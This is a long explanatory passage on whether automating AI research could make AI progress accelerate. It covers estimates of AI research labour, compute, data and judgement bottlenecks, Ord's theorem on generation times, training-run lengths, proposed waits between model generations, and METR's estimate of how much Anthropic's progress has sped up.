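The 17-month timetable starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in research labour when AI takes over from people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how large that jump could be. In late 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power to generate about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. How many workers this equals depends on how many tokens it takes to do a day of human work.

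One way to estimate that number is from the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to about 80 million workers. Another way is to count the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks. That comes to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

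Chan and colleagues use a similar method for AI research. They assume about 10 trillion tokens a day and 500,000 tokens for each researcher's day of work, based on a test of AI research tasks. This gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The frontier companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, not all of whom do research.

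These figures describe a possible future workforce, because today's models can't do everything a researcher does. They assume that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current systems. If it needed 100 times as much for a day's work, 20 million researchers would become 200,000. The figures also assume that the company devotes all the compute it has for running models to research, leaving none for customers. An older method, which compares computing power with estimates of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers, but even that is ten times the frontier companies' combined staff.

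The workforce would then grow as models became cheaper to run. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a workforce with a fixed budget would grow 100-fold in between eight months and two years. But part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, so growth that relied on better software alone would take longer.

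A jump in labour could speed up progress for a while even if *r* were below 1. Suppose research labour rises 1,000-fold overnight, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, which makes *r* 0.5. The pace of progress immediately rises about 32-fold, then declines as ideas get harder to find. Software improves 1,000-fold in a little under 13 months, which would take almost four years at today's pace. Progress becomes slower than it is now only after that. If AI took over research gradually, the extra progress would be spread over a longer period.

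Even if progress eventually fades, several years of improvement could therefore happen in about one year. That speed would come from a single increase in labour, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. But for governments trying to keep up with the technology, that first year might look much the same as self-sustaining acceleration.

### How many researchers can work at once

In the last example, the first doubling of software efficiency takes about five days. If λ were 1.40 instead, a 1,000-fold increase in labour would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take about 12 minutes. This is possible because the model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Economists have mostly tested the model on growth of a few per cent a year, where this problem hardly arises.

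*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't double productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once, but someone has to build it first.

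Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an early example. In the model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology needed to use them all.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, *r* determines the outcome as before. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier, progress can still accelerate without limit, but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

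Estimates of *r* are therefore more informative below the threshold than above it. If software has grown more slowly than research effort, fully automated research won't take off with fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. But if software has grown faster, the outcome still depends on how quickly researchers can improve their ability to work in parallel, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

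AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but that this would be a one-time increase. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes and try the same ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, though he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

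## Would shortages of computing power, data or human judgement stop the acceleration?

The case for acceleration so far rests on an almost unlimited supply of AI researchers. They would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips, find data to train new models, and rely on people for anything AI could not yet do. If one of these inputs stays scarce while research labour grows a thousandfold, the extra labour may achieve little.

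### How far labour can stand in for compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps the cost of a given amount of research as low as possible will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is near zero, the company needs compute and researchers in almost fixed proportions, as a bus company needs a driver for every bus.

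The usual formula for combining the two is:

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour and *F* is the resulting research effort. The halves give the inputs equal weight. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*). If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, research effort rises by these multiples:

| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
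|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, researchers soon have more good ideas than the chips can test, and adding more researchers can at most double the output. When σ is 2, researchers can make up for most of the shortage of chips by thinking more, for instance by working out in advance which experiments will fail.

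In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) combine this formula with the model in which ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, fully automated research accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, so progress must eventually slow unless ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so *r* has to exceed 1 divided by that weight. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of about one-third at OpenAI, based on spending, which raises the threshold to 3. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all below that threshold.

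Early versions of the compute objection took an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note arguing against the objection. That value would cap research effort at five or six times its present level.

Even with a ceiling on research effort, progress could be very fast for a few months. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrives overnight, λ and β are both 1, and software efficiency would otherwise keep doubling every 4.5 months. If the ceiling is six times today's research effort, software improves sixfold in about five and a half months instead of almost a year, and progress then becomes slower than it is now. If the ceiling is 32 times today's effort, software improves 32-fold in a little over six months instead of almost two years.

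### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the company's staff numbers, pay and research compute, and the rental price of computing power. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two must be easy to substitute for each other, so the size of the response gives an estimate of σ.

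The answer depends on what counts as a unit of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves while researchers' pay stays the same, and a company responds by quadrupling the compute it uses per researcher. Four is two squared, so the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is 2.

Now suppose the company's largest training runs also became four times bigger over the same period, and that an experiment must be a fixed fraction of their size to be informative. Each experiment then takes four times as much compute at half the price per unit, so it costs twice as much as before. The relative price of experiments has doubled, but the company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is zero.

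The real data show a similar pattern. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they count raw compute, and at −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they count experiments close to the size of frontier training runs. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would bring no extra progress without extra experiments.

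Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this, because a constant ratio assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. A different method of calculating compute prices also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold.

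One result counts against using raw compute as the unit. If it were the right unit, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell sharply. Both models may still be wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Are small experiments enough?

Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

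Forethought argues that experiments can stay small. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that *r* is above 1.

A sceptic can answer that experiments on models of a given ability teach researchers less as the best models improve. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, unless experiments used to be so plentiful that their number did not limit progress. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers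 grew over the same decade and could have partly made up for the fall in experiments.

Recent work gives some support to research on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Earlier researchers had found that trends fitted to such models were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues traced the problem to poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

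The smallest of these models train in under an hour on one chip, so trying hundreds of settings is practical. AI researchers could do this tedious work in bulk. Lourie and colleagues used the approach on a question about the Transformer's layout that had taken the field years to settle. But small errors compounded when they extrapolated exact losses to larger models, and they expect research on data to need different techniques.

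AI agents have also found improvements that carry over to somewhat longer training. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to make a small language model more efficient, with ten minutes of training for each attempt. A further search combined the discoveries into a new program. After an hour of training, the new program's model had a loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program's model with the same amount of computation.

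An hour-long experiment is only six times as long as a ten-minute one, and some of the most valuable past changes, such as the Transformer, helped mainly at large scale. A small experiment would have shown that the Transformer was better than the older LSTM, but it would have greatly understated the advantage at large scale.

Forethought also distrusts estimates of σ borrowed from other industries, because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median answer was six times.

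Forethought finds it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times today's pace and doubts that it is below 30 times, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, and a sceptic can accept a lower ceiling. Overall, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

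Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better evidence by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI agents as the labour to save money. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. But by the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. With ten times the labour, the difference would be clear (1.8-fold versus 4.3-fold), but no manager has seen a team grow that much without more compute.

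Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

### Text, synthetic data and the physical world

Data could run short even if compute did not. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and the standard advice since 2022 has been to increase both at the same rate. By that rule, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about √5, or 2.2, times as much text each year. The supply of internet text is growing much more slowly.

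If companies had a fixed stock of chips, their need for text would depend on the training methods they found. They would need more text to benefit from a method that processes it twice as fast, but not to benefit from one that lets a model learn twice as much from each page. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed most past progress to the second kind of method, which would make text a less serious constraint. But the two kinds of improvement were hard to separate in that study.

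Models can also write their own training material, known as synthetic data. This works best where a computer can check the output, as it often can in AI research. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows.

Physical experiments give feedback much more slowly than software tests. An agent that can test a change to a program in ten minutes gets 144 results a day. A biologist whose cells take two weeks to grow gets 26 results a year from each line of experiments, however quickly the biologist thinks. More laboratories would allow more experiments at once, but the cells would grow no faster. AI research has slow steps too, such as long training runs, but most of its feedback is digital. A shortage of physical data would therefore be more likely to slow AI's progress in medicine or materials science than to stop AI from improving AI.

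Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress credited to better algorithms really comes from better data. If so, the data bottleneck would be more serious, and Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could lower their odds of an intelligence explosion. Companies buy some of their best data from human experts, and they cannot copy those experts as they copy a model. To get past this limit, AI would have to learn to produce equally useful data itself.

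### The slowest tenth of the work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose research takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster but leaves the other 10% unchanged. The research now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the research would be only ten times faster. The arithmetic is the same as in the formula for labour and compute with σ at 0.5.

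Reducing the share of work that AI doesn't speed up helps far more than making AI faster at the rest. If AI did 99% of the work 100 times faster, the whole would run about 50 times faster.

A company could also move its staff from the automated work to the rest. If the slow 10% then ran ten times faster, the whole job would run more than 50 times faster. That might work for checking data, but it would work less well for choosing a project's direction, which relatively few people do well and a larger committee would probably not speed up. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would constrain progress.

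### Is research judgement one of those tasks?

Research judgement is an obvious possible bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of it in *TasteVal*, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. To separate judgement from programming, they had the model under test describe each experiment in words and a second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, write and run the code. The first model then read the results and decided what to try next.

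Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions. The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best human attempt at each problem was used as the standard.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved with 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

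These results also matter for the compute shortage, because a researcher who needs half as much experimenting can get twice as many results from the same chips. Extra thinking may also save compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it needed about 28% less compute to reach the same results, although the margin of error includes no improvement.

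A model that could predict every result would not need to run experiments. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, models' predictions closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they would close 90% of that gap by late 2030.

Recent models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors did, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results and regardless of compute, that quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

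The models didn't invent anything fundamentally new either. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a component missing from the published literature. But it also found none among the human experts' submissions, so the problems may have been too small and too short to require invention.

Weighing evidence looks like a more genuine weakness. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the scores, because researchers at the frontier rarely have such a clear measure of success. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. No experts attempted this harder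 version.

The test supplied all eight problems, so it didn't measure how well AI chooses what to work on. *rTaste* (2026), a study in which agents choose what to test after reading a paper, cites earlier reports that research agents often fail to complete experiments and are poor at judging when they have enough evidence. Judgement on a well-defined problem no longer looks like the 10% that AI can't speed up, but choosing the problem still might be.

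### When automation outruns the bottleneck

A bottleneck need not hold progress back for long if automation keeps shrinking it. Suppose the automated part of research takes almost no time. If people still do 10% of the work, research runs ten times as fast as it did without AI. If their share then halves every year, research runs 20 times as fast after one year, 40 times after two and 80 times after three, even though people remain the bottleneck throughout. If their share stops falling at 2%, research levels off at 50 times its pace without AI.

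*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several linked sectors. Research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

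Infinite growth is impossible, so the formula must fail before growth reaches that point. The result also depends on growth outside software, so it differs from the claim that an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has good data on the hardest tasks, so nobody knows whether automation will be fast enough.

### More compute from better chips and higher revenue

More compute could restart software research that had stalled for lack of it. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited labour, research effort can reach twice its starting level. If the company then doubles its compute, research effort can reach four times the starting level. Research can speed up only as fast as compute grows, but AI could help increase the supply of compute.

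Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. It puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops have better odds but would take longer. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

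AI revenue creates another loop, because better models bring in money that buys compute for the next ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, so loops can sustain one another even if each would fade by itself. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending on training compute and data adds 0.3, and spending on compute for research adds 0.2. The total is then 1.1, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

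A company can also outbid others for existing chips, which can be faster than building new capacity. But OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking all of it would have increased their compute only five- to sevenfold.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies have so far funded most of this spending with investors' money. This lets compute grow before the revenue arrives, but it also makes the loop depend on investors' expectations. If software progress slowed and investors were disappointed, companies might have to cut their spending on compute just when their researchers needed more of it.

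## How quickly can one generation of AI build the next?

Even if there are enough chips, data and judgement, an AI system can't speed up research until it is finished. The equations in the last two sections leave out this wait, because they treat capability as rising continuously, with each small improvement immediately helping with the next. In practice, a company finds better methods, spends weeks or months training a model with them, and then puts the new model to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

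A round of AI development can last months, so a smooth curve may be a misleading way to describe progress. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also happens in rounds, but they are much shorter. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, and the volume rises in steps so short that a smooth curve describes them well enough.

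Suppose each round takes six months and squares a capability score that starts at 2. The score rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. Its doubling time falls from six months to three, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. The score still never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of six-month rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. It would become infinite on a definite date in a continuous model where the rate of improvement rose with the square of capability.

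### When growth could become infinite

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ the capability gained in it. Capability becomes infinite by a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The round times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite number.
- The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite number, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that number, however many rounds there are. But if the round times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and their gains take capability past every level.

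Takeoff will be slow if each generation of AI keeps taking too long to build the next, even if each generation is a huge improvement. If build times shorten fast enough, a constant gain of one point of capability per generation is enough for a fast takeoff.

Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years when Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined in 1985 that AI would take over the research behind faster chips. Each doubling in chip speed would then double the researchers' speed and halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, ½ a year and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. In real chip research, each doubling takes more labour and money than the last, and new production methods take time to develop however fast the researchers think.

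Even if the length of each round shrinks towards zero, capability may never become infinite in a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. The total keeps growing without limit, so infinitely many rounds would take forever.

### A floor under the rounds

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. If generation times can keep shrinking without limit, infinitely many generations fit into 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the times stop shrinking after about 25 months, and capability then doubles every month.

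| Shortest possible round | When rounds stop getting shorter | Rounds finished within 30 months | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Never | Infinitely many | Infinite |
| One week | About 29 months | 19 | About 520,000-fold |
| One month | About 25 months | 13 | About 8,000-fold |
| Three months | About 15 months | 8 | 256-fold |
| Six months (no shortening) | Immediately | 5 | 32-fold |

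With a three-month floor, capability eventually grows 16-fold a year. If capability means effective compute, that is slower than the 30-fold annual growth in the earlier example based on current trends. To exceed 30-fold with three-month rounds, a company would need to gain more than about 2.3-fold in each round. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the floor and the gain per round, and with a floor, very fast growth requires large gains in every round.

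### Training runs

The training run is the most obvious candidate for a minimum time between generations. Runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. If a company spends three months on research and three on training, and AI makes the research 100 times faster, the full cycle shortens from six months to just over three.

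Three-month training runs are a problem for the 17-month timetable to a tenfold pace, in which the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. One run could deliver several doublings at once, but the better model couldn't help with the research until the run ended. The timetable works only if training gets much shorter or most improvements don't require a new run.

Companies can shorten training by using some of the gains from more efficient methods to save time instead of adding capability. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case where software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining,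 it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of training. Progress still accelerates, but takes about 20% longer to do so.

The delay is much longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have had a reason to shorten their runs. Forethought also modelled a company whose training methods double in efficiency every month, about ten times today's pace, from the day AI takes over. These are the months until capability becomes infinite in the model, which stands in for reaching some real limit:

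| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining at least doubles the time in every case, and starting with a 100-day training run more than triples it. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter first or companies make large gains without retraining. It calls the work a rough research note. The spreadsheets assume that better methods turn smoothly into more capable researchers.

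Faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their training runs. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start training now, or wait for better methods and chips and train for less time. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate of *g* a year, the run that gives the most effective compute lasts 1/*g* years. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. The nine-month limit mentioned earlier comes from this calculation. If methods improved ten times as fast, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best length about a month.

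The three-month length of a training run is therefore partly a business decision. But on the same chips, a one-month run does only a third as much computation, so the company would have to train three times as efficiently to get an equally good model.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Companies can also improve an existing model by training it further on particular skills, giving it better tools, or rewriting the software around it that plans its work and checks the results, often called a scaffold. Some of these changes take minutes to test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that Anthropic's informal figure of threefold a year for such improvements is close to its figure for better training methods, 2.8-fold. If both are right, about half of software progress did not require training a new model from scratch.

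It is less clear whether these improvements could continue for long without a new model. Ord argues that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably find some gains and then run out, because the model inside stays the same. The fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

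### Steps that have to happen in order

More chips don't always make a training run or experiment finish sooner because, as Trammell points out, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. For example, each adjustment to a model's parameters starts from the parameters the previous adjustment produced. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten each one.

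Running a series of experiments in parallel can save time, but it can take much more compute when each experiment depends on earlier results. Suppose a new training method involves ten design choices with three options each, and the best option for each depends on the choices before it. If each test takes a day, a team can test the three options for one choice each day and finish in ten days with 30 tests. To finish in one day, it would have to test all 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations at once. Good judgement would rule out most of them, but the team would still need far more compute than for the original 30 tests.

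Trying every possible version of a whole model is impossible. A model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Some problems may need many steps in sequence whatever the method. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues this for problems ranging from mathematical reasoning to physical simulation. No one knows how much of AI research is like this. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time and seeing at what team size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

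### How long a round takes now

In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, with training taking about three months of that time. Releases have since become more frequent. OpenAI still took a little over a year to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, though it released other models in between. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were only two months apart. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 within seven weeks in autumn 2026 (商傳媒, *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破*, 2026), but these belong to one generation.

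None of these gaps is a generation time, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or start training its successor before the model is ready to help. Two releases can also share the same pretraining. To measure a generation time, an outsider would need to know when a model began contributing to research and when a successor built with its help began contributing too. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

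Governments could also require a wait before a new frontier model may help build the next one, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Progress would continue during such a wait because older models could keep doing research, but the gains from each new model would take longer to feed into the next.

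### From acceleration to a plateau

If generation times have a floor and each round improves capability by a similar percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through these stages:

1. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster, machine-driven pace.
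4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The third stage could be long, short or missing, depending on how high the ceiling is. In the example with a one-month floor, a ceiling at 100 times the starting level would stop growth while the rounds were still getting shorter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times more efficient after AI automates AI research. If each round doubled efficiency until software reached the ceiling, getting there would take about 37 months at the low end of that range and almost six years at the high end. Without the floor, either would take no more than 30 months.

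An intelligence explosion can go no further than the limit of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some things, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Resources impose a lower limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips may also fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks may be far from the best way to use those chips. Progress could stop at an even lower level if the training data lacks knowledge that people rarely write down, or if the first AI system in the process has a flaw that its successors can't overcome. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

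Forethought doubts that the ceiling is just above human level. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, but that is no reason to think they are the cleverest possible. A common estimate puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be a large gain. However, this comparison leaves out what evolution had already built into the brain, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain.

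### Finite growth can still be too fast

Ord's theorem makes infinite growth look less likely than the continuous models suggest, but it does not show that progress will be manageable. Suppose each round doubles capability and the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓ and so on. Capability never becomes infinite, yet it doubles a thousand times in the first seven and a half years. Suppose instead that the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to a score that starts at 1. The score reaches infinity after about 100 years and seven months, but after a century it is only about 500.

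Measurements over a limited period can't settle which kind of growth is under way, because the theorem's two conditions depend on every later round. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a continuous model might project that it would become infinite by some date. But if the pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and still finite on every later date. For the same reason, an estimate of *r* above 1 is weak evidence of how far any acceleration will go, which also depends on the trend in *r* and the lowest achievable generation time.

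Faster AI research could cause trouble even if the speedup stayed constant. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does now. A government that took two years to pass a law would then be regulating systems 20 years behind the newest ones, measured at today's pace.

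## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Overall progress at the AI companies is still far below ten times its old pace. The best outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which puts progress at Anthropic at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic gave METR far more internal data than outsiders normally see. METR also guessed how much of the speedup was due to AI.

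### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they didn't ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

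METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
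| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The second row of the table therefore better reflects what we can conclude from the index alone.

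METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case their history is a poor baseline for Anthropic's.

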